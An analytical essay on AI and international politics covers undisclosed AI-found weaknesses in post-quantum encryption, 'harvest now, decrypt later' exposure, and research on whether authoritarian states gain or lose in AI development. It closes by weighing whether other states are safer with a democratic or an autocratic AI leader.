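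The new standards are also open to some doubt. On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of them. The company saw no practical way to break them but said it was somewhat less confident in their long-term security. A sensible migration therefore makes it easy to replace the algorithms again.

Organisations that know about the secret findings have reacted differently. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its existing deadline, which is the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. AI companies run modern software and can move faster than a government, so their haste doesn't mean that encryption will fail in 2027. But a government that hasn't been briefed has little evidence beyond these mixed reactions.

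### How long secrets stay exposed

New encryption protects only future messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it (quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI speeds up Europe’s post-quantum encryption race* (2026) calls this tactic "harvest now, decrypt later".

A rule proposed by the mathematician Michele Mosca shows when it becomes a problem. Data are exposed if

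x + y > z,

where x is the number of years they must stay secret, y the years needed to migrate and z the years until an adversary can break the encryption. Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 5 and the encryption lasts 8. A cable sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 15, but an adversary can read it from year 8. That is 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 years of exposure. A cable sent today would be exposed for two years, and no upgrade can now protect it if someone has already stored a copy.

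The table shows the exposure of the last cable sent under the old encryption, with x still at 10. The exposure can't exceed 10 years, because after that the cable no longer needs to be secret.

| Years until the encryption fails (z) | Exposure if migration takes 5 years | Exposure if migration takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | none |
| 15 | none | none |
| 8 | 7 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 10 years | 9 years |

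A state that doesn't know z cannot safely plan for its average. Suppose the ministry thinks there is an 80% chance that z is 25 years and a 20% chance that it is 3. The average is 20.6 years, well above the 15 years of x + y, so a ministry that planned for it would expect no exposure, despite a 20% chance of 10 years' exposure. The ten spare years it would have if z were 25 do nothing to protect the secrets it would lose if z were 3, so it has to plan for a z close to 3.

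The information gap costs other countries money even if no one reads their messages. A state that knew z was 25 could replace equipment as it wore out. One that doesn't know must either pay for a rushed migration that may prove unnecessary or accept the risk. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration can also take down important systems.

For signatures, x is zero because forging one reveals no old secret, so the danger arises only if y, the migration time, is greater than z, the time until attackers can forge signatures. A five-year migration would finish in time if z were eight years, but if z were three, attackers would have two years to forge updates. The command networks of small nuclear forces may face a similar problem if they use the affected algorithms to authenticate orders.

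The value of z also differs for each adversary. If computing power is the main obstacle, as the companies' private remarks suggest, the United States could have a lower z than China because it has far more computing capacity. A country such as India or Brazil should use the lowest z among the states it wants to keep out, which may include the United States.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including India, Pakistan and Iran. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it and had machines rigged so that American and German codebreakers could read the customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the full story in February 2020.

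The Soviet Union and China, the main rivals of the United States, largely escaped because they did not buy the machines. The victims were mostly other states, including some American allies. Customers had warnings, including Iran's widely reported arrest of one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying. Several governments cancelled orders, but others kept buying, apparently because suspicion alone was not enough to make them replace equipment that seemed to work.

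But the December weaknesses are harder to keep secret than Crypto AG's, because anyone can study the mathematics of a public standard, while the CIA and the BND controlled what went into Crypto AG's machines. A closer precedent is differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by comparing how they scramble similar messages. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two academics in Israel, published it in 1990. IBM's knowledge also did some good, because the company had used it to strengthen a cipher that became an American standard.

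The estimate of sixteen years is probably too long for a secret that AI helped to find, because Chinese models trail American ones by only months. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models, so their lead here may be longer, and a rival would also need the right experts. Even a two-year lead would end before the American and British deadlines in 2030.

### Should the companies have told everyone?

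American officials seem to have worried most about theft. Faisal cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. He could not establish whether all the companies complied. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* that the NSA has since disputed these reports.

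The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued in Fortune on 4 December that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Companies and independent experts told the government much the same, and said that controls on research would harm national security (Geller 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). The timing is another reason to continue the research. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), pointed out in July that the world is now choosing new algorithms, so this is an ideal moment to find out which ones are weak.

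Whether to publish the results is a separate question, and Goldwasser herself wants careful disclosure. The case for restricting disclosure is strong. A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw within days, but replacing cryptography takes years, and attackers could use a published method throughout that time. They could also use it on messages they had already stored. Telling more governments also makes a leak more likely. If each had a 3% chance of leaking the method, the chance of a leak would be 14% with five governments and 60% with thirty.

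Most governments need to know which algorithms to replace first and how quickly, but they don't need the method. Sharing this information would help attackers a little, since a rival could have its own mathematicians and models work on the right problem. However, Valsorda found a likely candidate for the affected algorithm in public guidance within two days, and Chinese experts can read the same document. Vague warnings therefore hinder China less than they confuse countries with few cryptographers of their own.

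Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the findings. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explained that the attack affected no system in use. Other researchers could run the code to see whether it recovered the keys, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out. A government that has not been briefed on the December findings has to trust the companies, the NSA or Britain.

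The NSA is an awkward agency to trust with this, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal a security flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography at all. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the agency had exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, for at least two years, and the NSA denied it.

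European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of whether their digital infrastructure is secure, according to *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026). Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to have a say in such decisions, but under his plan those people could all be American.

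A better compromise would be to tell other countries' cybersecurity agencies now which algorithms are affected, with a realistic estimate of the urgency, and to publish the method once the most important systems have moved off those algorithms. Anthropic already has a contact at the EU's agency, ENISA, through their work on Mythos 5, but would probably want the US government's agreement before sharing this information.

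## Do authoritarian states develop AI differently?

American companies found the weaknesses that alarmed governments in December, and American officials chose which allies to tell. If China took the lead, an authoritarian government would decide which states to tell. Other states therefore have reason to ask whether China's political system makes that lead more likely. Some scholars think autocracies have an advantage in AI because they collect more data and face fewer legal limits. Others think censorship and fear hold back researchers in autocracies.

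### Why an autocracy might gain or lose

AI systems learn from data, and a government that watches its people closely collects a great deal of it. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes how such a state can use surveillance data as a subsidy. The police give a domestic company access to video or records that its foreign competitors can't get. The company builds better AI, which the police use to watch people more effectively, and the extra data improves the next version. The paper presents this as a causal diagram without equations, so it gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

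In authoritarian states, weak privacy laws make it easier to share data. The state is also a large and reliable customer for surveillance technology, and it can steer money into AI through state-owned companies and investment funds.

But authoritarian states also make research harder. Karpa and colleagues compare censorship to a tax on information. In 2013, for example, Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the Chinese internet and $14.50 for access to the rest of the internet. Officials may also manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them, which leaves researchers with distorted data. Universities sometimes allocate money for political rather than scientific reasons.

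Surveillance may also make people less creative. Psychologists compare a creative task to a maze with several exits. Someone who worries about being judged takes the quickest way out, while someone who enjoys the maze explores it and may find a better route. In one set of experiments, surveillance reduced people's motivation if they thought the watcher wanted to control them, but increased it if they thought the watcher wanted to help. Surveys from around 2020 found that most Chinese citizens didn't object to digital surveillance, so the effect on Chinese engineers could be small. Nobody had tested this effect comprehensively when Karpa and colleagues wrote.

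Entrepreneurs in an autocracy face political risk too, because the government can seize a company or punish its founder. The best researchers may emigrate, as many scientists did from Nazi Germany in the 1930s. How many researchers an autocracy loses this way depends partly on whether its democratic rivals admit them.

Karpa and colleagues thought China might overtake the United States in AI if progress came from feeding more data to existing methods, but that the United States would probably stay ahead if progress came from new ideas. Between 2015 and 2019, Chinese institutions held 13 of the top 20 places by number of AI papers published, but only one of the top 20 in an index of papers in leading science journals. That fits the idea that surveillance encourages quantity over quality. But the index covers AI applied to the sciences, so it is a poor measure of who could build the best general-purpose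 models.

### What police data did for Chinese companies

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether the data subsidy works. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and matched them with a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then counted the software products each company registered with the government and sorted them into commercial, government and general-use products.

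A police contract brings a company data, but also money, a better reputation and political connections. To isolate the effect of data, the researchers looked only at companies whose first government contract came from a public security agency. They compared 387 companies whose contracts came from places with many surveillance cameras per person to 532 whose contracts came from places with few. Both groups got the usual benefits of a police contract, but the first group probably got much more video of faces.

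The table gives the estimated increase in the number of software products three years after the contract.

| Type of software | Few cameras | Many cameras | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The difference of 1.9 commercial products (uncertainty range about 0.8 to 2.9) is about 20% of what companies had produced before their contracts. Companies with little access to data also released many more products after a police contract, so the extra data accounts for only about a quarter of the increase in the data-rich group.

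The data might not have helped commercial software at all, because a company that assigns engineers to a police project has fewer left for other customers. David Yang suggests in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that companies avoided this problem because they could use the same algorithm for both kinds of work. For example, an algorithm that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next can also follow a shopper through a department store.

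The two groups' software output had followed similar paths before the contracts, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect better companies winning better contracts. Companies in the data-rich group did have more capital on average, about $35 million compared with $20 million, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for capital, company age and earlier output. It also held when they left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai. The split between commercial and government software is less certain, because the program that sorted products by customer had a median accuracy of only 72%, although stricter sorting rules gave much the same result.

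### Does repression pay for innovation?

A government might benefit twice from these contracts if the software also kept it in power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for such a cycle using 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020 that news reports described as protests, political demands or threats. After unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events in a quarter), police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter.

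Unrest and AI purchases could both be common in fast-growing cities without one causing the other, so the study also used the weather to help predict unrest. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home in one city while protests go ahead elsewhere, but the storm itself gives the police little reason to buy software. Unrest that the weather helped to predict was still followed by more AI purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

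The software seems to have reduced unrest. Where the police already had one standard deviation more AI than average, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect on it. Where they had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by more than half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies had no clear effect, which suggests that the police systems mattered and not just a well-run local government. The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, though, and in two of its four versions it is not statistically significant at the usual level.

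The last step was to see whether contracts issued after unrest led to innovation. Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of them were commercial.

The part of the cycle in which police contracts lead to commercial innovation is harder to measure. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts led to 5.5 more commercial products than other government contracts in the same troubled places. Once they adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to 2.0, which could be due to chance. They argue that this adjustment removes part of the real effect, because the money from a contract is one way it helps a company. When they used the weather to identify troubled places, the adjusted difference was 1.6 and unlikely to be due to chance. Police contracts probably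 increased commercial innovation, but the estimates are consistent with anything from one or two additional products to more than five.

Beraja and colleagues count new products, which are mostly small inventions rather than breakthroughs. They do not think that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI. They find no sign that the contracts hurt other facial-recognition companies, but they can't tell whether the work drew people and money away from other kinds of AI.

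Democracies can use the same method. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for early work on the internet, which had enormous commercial effects. Britain's National Health Service holds medical records that would be very useful for training AI, and has signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services. The demand for software to suppress protest is the part of the cycle found mainly in autocracies.

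### From face recognition to frontier models

Facial recognition is close to an ideal case for the data theory, because the police own the most useful data and want the product. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data. A few years ago, Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government ranking of facial-recognition accuracy.

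Today's frontier language models learn largely from text and computer code, much of which anyone can collect. Video from Chinese streets would not help a model find a flaw in an operating system. The studies by Beraja and colleagues also cover contracts only up to 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. They are good evidence that government data can help companies, but they do little to show that China has an advantage in frontier models.

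Even in fields where government data would help, the state may not share it. Karpa and colleagues cite research from 2019 that found Chinese data for self-driving cars, speech recognition and robotics was often worse than American or European data. Local officials had no reason to release it and feared trouble if they did. The security services shared data more readily because they wanted the resulting products.

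Computing power is the bigger problem for the data theory. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born technology investor, wrote in 2018 that once a country had enough computing power and good engineers, the quantity of data would decide the contest. China still does not have enough computing power, so the restrictions on its chips limit what it can do with its data, however much the police collect.

### The trouble with censored data

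Data from a frightened population can also make AI less accurate. The political scientist Eddie Yang (not the David Yang of the facial-recognition studies) trained AI to recognise posts that Chinese censors would remove. According to the abstract of his paper, as given in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell furthest during crises, when people reveal what they really think.

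Repression can distort the data used to train AI, because people hide their opposition. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people oppose a policy. In an open society, all 400 might say so. Under repression, perhaps 20 do, while the other 380 post praise to stay out of trouble. If the 600 supporters also post praise, an AI would be trained on 980 favourable posts, 39% of them from opponents. Collecting a thousand times as many posts would not help, because opponents would still write the same share. In a crisis, those opponents may suddenly write openly, in language that was rare in the training data. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) warns that failing to detect opposition in this way could make a regime less stable.

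In the mid-2010s, the Chinese government produced roughly 448 million fake social media posts a year, mainly to distract people from politics. A model trained on Chinese social media may learn from those posts as if ordinary people had written them. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that neither more data nor more computing power is enough to fix this.

Nathan Law, a democracy activist and former Hong Kong legislator, makes a similar argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *How Governments Use Tech to Erode Democracy*. He accepts that AI helps Chinese censors block posts before anyone sees them, rather than deleting them later, as they once did. But he says that the more tightly they restrict speech, the less useful material they have for training the software.

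This is consistent with the findings about facial recognition, because a camera records a person's face whether or not she says what she thinks. Repression therefore distorts data about opinions much more than data about faces, movements or purchases, and an autocracy can be good at tracking its opponents while misjudging how many there are.

Autocracies can also use data from freer countries. Yang found that such data improves AI censorship, presumably because people there say openly what Chinese citizens keep to themselves. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Roberts, describes how autocracies use data from democracies to improve their tools of repression, while democracies train models on data that repression has distorted. The Journal of Democracy, which published the article in October 2023, summarises it as saying that autocracies have the advantage. Yang and Roberts's work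 therefore concerns the limits of AI for political control, and it should not reassure democracies that autocracies will fall behind.

Test results give little sign that censorship damages Chinese models in general, even though developers have to spend effort on keeping them from giving forbidden answers. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, reports the hope that chatbots might undermine dictatorships because they are so difficult to censor. In the American government's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems but fell far behind on hacking. Political censorship seems unlikely to weaken a model's hacking but leave its mathematics intact. A shortage of computing power or different training priorities is a more plausible explanation. Political control could do more harm to a model's answers about history, public opinion or Chinese policy,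 which a foreign ministry might care about more than mathematics.

### Autocracies that loosen their grip

Autocracies can change how much control they exert, though the two theories treat it as fixed. In *Autocracy 2.0* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind argues that some autocracies loosen control enough to let companies and researchers innovate while keeping hold of political power. On this view, people who predicted that China could not become an innovative economy without becoming a democracy were wrong because they assumed its leaders would control everything equally tightly.

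China's internet censorship fits her argument. Karpa and colleagues review research that found Chinese censors leave up much criticism of the government and concentrate on removing posts that could lead to collective action. This lets people exchange useful information and lets Beijing learn about bad local officials, while making protest difficult to organise. Chinese AI companies also have enough freedom to compete fiercely and publish their models for the world to use.

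But a government that has loosened control can tighten it again. According to Beraja and colleagues, the Chinese authorities detained Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, for months after he angered the Communist Party. China's broader campaign against its large technology companies in 2021 showed the others that the government still had power over them. An entrepreneur who has seen this may avoid a project that could make her too powerful, even if nobody has told her to stop. Beraja and colleagues suggest that AI companies might be safer than others because a government that depends on their software has more to lose by ruining them.

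The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) is more confident that authoritarian rule helps AI, and she extends the argument to the United Arab Emirates. Her article, also published in The Strategist as *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, describes the Chinese government as policymaker, supplier, customer and investor at once. The Emirates have a similar system. The state-funded Technology Innovation Institute developed the Falcon language model, which in 2023 matched or beat models from Meta and Alphabet on several measures. The country's national security adviser chairs G42, its leading AI company, and Emirati companies have trained models on anonymised hospital records. European companies would face many legal obstacles to doing the same.

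Zhang also points to a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which people in China and Saudi Arabia were the most optimistic about AI. She suggests that familiarity with government surveillance tools may have made people more willing to trust commercial AI. But people in an autocracy may tell a pollster what they think the government wants to hear, a problem that Yang also found in social media posts.

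The Emirates are a useful comparison because, as Zhang notes, they could buy American chips far more freely than China could. They also had an authoritarian government, a great deal of money and cheap electricity. This combination was not enough to produce a frontier model, since every one since 2023 has been American. But the comparison can't show whether authoritarian rule helped or hurt, because the Emirates are a small country with a limited supply of engineers, and rich democracies such as Canada and South Korea haven't built a frontier model either.

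### A comparison of thirty countries

Comparing many countries should help separate the effect of a country's type of government from other factors. The Brazilian political scientist Fernando Filgueiras compared 30 developing countries, using data on their political systems from the Bertelsmann Foundation in Germany and data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. He concluded that the authoritarian countries got better results from their AI policies.

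His method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of conditions that regularly go with an outcome. Each country gets a score from 0 to 1 for how authoritarian it is (x) and another for how well it does in AI (y). A common measure of how reliably authoritarian rule goes with success is

consistency = (sum of the smaller of x and y for each country) ÷ (sum of x).

Suppose three invented countries have authoritarian scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and AI scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The smaller of each country's two scores add up to 1.6, and the authoritarian scores add up to 1.8. Dividing the first total by the second gives a consistency of 0.89, which researchers would usually consider high. Adding a very successful democracy, with an authoritarian score of 0.1 and an AI score of 0.9, leaves the consistency at 0.89. High consistency can therefore be evidence that autocracies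 tend to do well in AI without being evidence that democracies do worse.

The method suits samples of this size, but it does not estimate how much better a country would do if its government changed. The sample also leaves out the rich democracies, including the United States. Filgueiras's finding is evidence that an authoritarian developing country can carry out an AI strategy effectively, perhaps because its ministries face less opposition, but carrying out such a strategy is very different from training a frontier model.

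Differences in wealth and industry could explain much of any difference in AI development between autocracies and democracies. A World Bank analysis compares countries' readiness for AI with the variety and sophistication of what they produce and export. Countries with more complex economies would be expected to be better prepared, so the analysis looks for those that exceed this expectation. Without this adjustment, a study comparing autocracies and democracies could easily attribute to the form of government what was due to a country's industry and universities.

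More recent research doesn't fill the gap. Sun (2025) examines why some states regulate AI centrally while others leave more to companies and local bodies, testing income, research capacity and the level of ethical risk as explanations. Because the study is about how states govern AI, its answer would not show which states develop it best.

### Why the 2026 frontier can't settle the argument

Neither theory alone predicts the 2026 frontier well. China's best models trail by about seven months, when they should lead if state data and directed money were decisive. But China has stayed within fourteen months of the frontier since 2023 and has dozens of strong developers, so censorship and political risk have not crippled its AI development.

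The United States and China differ in many ways besides their political systems, so it is hard to tell from comparing them whether the American system is slightly better for AI. China has about four times as many people, much lower income per person and far less computing power, and American export controls keep it from buying the best chips.

Suppose the American lead of seven months is the sum of two parts, one due to the type of government and one due to everything else. All of these combinations fit the facts equally well:

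| Months of American lead due to type of government | Months due to chips, wealth, size and the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| −5 | 12 | 7 |

In the last row, authoritarian rule speeds China up by five months, but disadvantages in other areas slow it by twelve. With only two leading countries to compare, it remains unknown whether authoritarian rule helps or hinders AI development. Adding more Chinese models to the comparison wouldn't help, because their developers all work under the same government.

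Export controls make the problem harder. If the United States restricts chip sales to China because China is authoritarian, the chip shortage is partly a consequence of the type of government, and adjusting for chip access would remove part of the effect being measured. If it restricts them because China is a powerful rival, the shortage is a separate influence on how China develops AI. The United Arab Emirates is also authoritarian but has easier access to chips, which suggests that rivalry matters more than authoritarian rule in these restrictions.

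The studies of Chinese companies avoid this problem by comparing companies within one country, under the same laws, export controls and government. Their findings about police data are therefore much more reliable than any comparison between China and the United States. But for the same reason, the studies can't estimate how the same companies would have done in a democracy.

Changes within China could provide more evidence. If Beijing tightened its control of AI companies while their chip supply stayed the same, and their models then fell further behind, that would support the theory that control hurts innovation. If Chinese companies got enough chips and still trailed, something other than chips would have to explain the gap, perhaps politics. For now, a government in Tokyo or Jakarta that wants to know whether China will overtake the United States should pay more attention to chip factories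 than to theories about autocracy. It should also consider measures of success other than model quality. If Jeffrey Ding is right that widespread use matters more than invention, a state could gain the most from AI without ever having the best model.

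## Does it matter to other states whether the leader is a democracy?

Governments such as Japan's and Indonesia's have to consider whether they would be safer with a democracy or a dictatorship leading in AI, regardless of which is better at building it. A common view in Washington is that a democracy with a large lead would threaten other states much less than a dictatorship with the same lead.

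### The case for a democratic lead

The best-known argument that a democracy should develop superintelligence first is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.

One argument for wanting a democracy to lead is that AI could free a dictator from every check on his power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or join a coup. Robots that obeyed a single person would do neither, and AI could search the whole population for signs of disloyalty. Such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely and impose his will on other countries. Aschenbrenner, who makes this argument, doesn't know which values are right, so he prefers a system that lets people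 experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. He says his argument doesn't depend on Americans having better values.

The other reason, he argues, is that a lead of two years would let the democracies slow down at dangerous moments to make sure they could control their AI, while a lead of two months would force them to race. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he says, it could offer its adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in their affairs, in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

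The American lead averages seven months, which is much closer to two months than to two years. Aschenbrenner's example of a pause lasts six months, which would leave the United States one month ahead if China kept going.

Aschenbrenner says little about what restrains an elected leader. The usual answer is that a president who starts a disastrous war may lose the next election, courts can block an unlawful order, and a free press can expose a secret programme. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, for example, soon faced a lawsuit and questions from Congress. But these institutions exist mainly to protect Americans. British and French users had no vote, and American organisations regained access first.

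Political scientists have found that democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with one another, a pattern they call the democratic peace. Dean Babst pioneered the use of data to study it in 1964. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2026), a brief from Stanford University, calls it one of the few "law-like" regularities in international relations and finds that most studies support it. Sceptics attribute the peace to trade or shared Cold War alliances rather than democracy.

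The pattern applies only to pairs of democracies. Democracies have fought many autocracies, and in January 2026 American forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates therefore have less reason than Japan to feel secure under an American lead.

The democratic peace also applies only to war. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and the CIA read some allies' messages through Crypto AG's encryption machines. Voters can't punish a government for interference they never hear about, and a large lead in AI could make such interference much easier.

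### The realist reply

Realists hold that states must look after themselves because no authority stands above them. They would judge the leading state by its capabilities, since intentions can change much faster than capabilities, which take years to build. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland. The island belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, a fellow democracy and NATO ally. His refusal gave Denmark a new reason to think about American weapons, even though the weapons themselves had not changed.

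Suppose each American presidential election had a 5% chance of producing a government hostile to a particular ally. Over five elections, the chance of at least one such government would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An ally that weakened its own defences because today's president was friendly would take a considerable risk. But elections also remove hostile governments, while a hostile dictator may stay for decades. Realists therefore have a good argument against depending on a democratic leader, but a weaker one against preferring a democratic leader to a dictatorship.

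Changing intentions are also a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposed deal. If the United States had a decisive advantage, nobody could make it keep its promise not to interfere. He compares the deal to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the bomb. But the Soviet Union, which had a large arsenal of its own, helped negotiate the treaty behind that regime in the 1960s, so the United States did not impose it from a position of unchallenged superiority. The United States came closest to such superiority in the 1990s, and even then it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

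Other critics object even if American intentions stay good, because they think Aschenbrenner treats American national security as if it were international security. A larger lead might make Americans safer and other people less safe. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) warns that it might provoke China into moving against Taiwan. Taiwan would then be harmed by a race that the United States had run for its own safety.

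The same essay predicts that the leading laboratories will keep their most advanced capabilities private and work closely with Washington, so even allies won't be able to tell how close anyone is to AGI. The secrecy over the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 fits this prediction.

Aschenbrenner could reply that third states can't choose a world in which nobody leads. If the alternatives are a Chinese lead or a close race, many of them would prefer an American lead. That is a reasonable argument for the United States being ahead, but it doesn't show that widening the gap quickly would be good for Taiwan.

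### Are voters reluctant to attack a democracy?

Voters may be one reason democracies don't fight each other. Tomz and Weeks (2013) tested this in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* by surveying roughly 1,300 Americans and 760 Britons about a hypothetical country that was about to get nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, while the rest of the description stayed the same. Calling it a democracy lowered support for a military strike by about 11 percentage points in the United States and 13 in Britain.

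The respondents' reasons matter for AI. They opposed striking a nuclear-armed democracy mainly because they saw it as less of a threat and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. Expecting the strike to fail or have worse consequences was a smaller factor.

Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Weeks, repeated the experiment in early 2023 with around 3,000 people in each of seven democracies. The effect was clear in the United States, Germany, Japan, Brazil and Israel. The evidence was weaker in Nigeria, and there was no effect in India. The average effect across the seven countries was about half the size of the original.

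Indian respondents supported democratic norms less strongly than the others did, which may explain part of the result. The researchers also suggest that Indians have learned not to expect peace from other democracies because of conflict with Pakistan, which has been a democracy for significant parts of its history. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999 while both had elected governments.

Experiments in China have given mixed results. In one, Chinese respondents were as reluctant to attack democracies as Western voters are. This fits poorly with the theory that elections turn public reluctance into peace, because Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections. In another, Chinese respondents didn't distinguish between democracies and other states once the survey specified whether the United Nations had approved the use of force.

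Some critics argue that race explains the original finding, because Americans who read the word "democracy" imagine a mostly white country. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the critics' data. Democracy lowered support for a strike by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when the description left out race, and by 0.25 when it specified race. The difference is small, but its margin of error is about 0.35, so this comparison alone can't rule out a large role for race. Stronger evidence against the critics' explanation is that democracy still had a statistically significant effect when the survey specified race, while race itself had no significant effect.

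The findings apply best to a democratic middle power that suddenly pulls ahead in AI. If South Korea did so, American voters would probably feel less threatened than if an autocracy did, and fewer of them would support attacking its data centres.

Most third states worry instead about how a democracy behaves when it has the superior technology itself, which the experiments did not test. The experiments involved an open military strike, but a government could sabotage a foreign laboratory's software without seeking public support, or slow a country's access to AI models without most voters regarding it as an attack.

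### Leaders who need fewer people

Advanced AI might also weaken the restraints that make a democracy trustworthy. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers share power and finds that they often did so because they needed people. Governments that wanted mass armies offered the vote in return for military service, and most European countries introduced universal suffrage around major wars. Governments also needed taxes to pay for those wars and, later, educated workers for industry. If machines did the fighting and most of the work, rulers would have less reason to share power with citizens.

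Foreign policy also depends on people who might not cooperate. A secret operation against another state needs staff to plan it and carry it out, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. If it needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of refusing or talking, the chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If AI reduced the staff to ten, the chance would be about 82%. An elected president could also have an army of obedient robots, which Aschenbrenner fears in the hands of a dictator.

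Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago and stayed democracies, which is some reason to doubt that democracy would collapse as soon as armies no longer needed citizens. Both countries still needed taxpayers and workers, however. Von Knebel also expects drones to replace only some soldiers in the near term, but warns that modern democracy is too young to provide many cases to learn from.

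AI companies might provide a new check on how a government uses AI. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, much as an officer might refuse an order. But a government can punish a company or buy from a more willing one, so other states shouldn't rely heavily on this check.

AI could loosen the restraints on autocrats as well. Dictators depend on party officials and military officers, who can sometimes remove them. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) suggests that China's AI industry could give Xi Jinping a new group of allies whose success depends on him, making him less dependent on established elites. Kaire thinks no one yet knows how far this has gone.

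If AI weakened the restraints on government in both democracies and autocracies, the difference between them would probably shrink, because democracies have more restraints to lose. A country's form of government can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Kaire's interview cites an estimate by the V-Dem Project, which measures democracy worldwide, that 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. An ally that commits to a democratic leader for twenty years therefore risks that state ceasing to be a democracy within that time.

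### What the leader sells abroad

A leading state can affect other countries' politics through the technology it exports, even without threatening them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for facial-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021, collected mostly from company announcements and news reports. China made 250 of these deals and the United States 215.

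The average mature democracy had 2.4 deals with the United States and 1.6 with China, while the average autocracy or weak democracy had 0.8 with the United States and 2.2 with China. Richer countries buy more advanced technology of every kind, so the researchers also compared these deals with trade in other new technologies, such as robots and genomic products. Relative to that trade, Chinese surveillance exports still went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, but American ones were not skewed toward either group.

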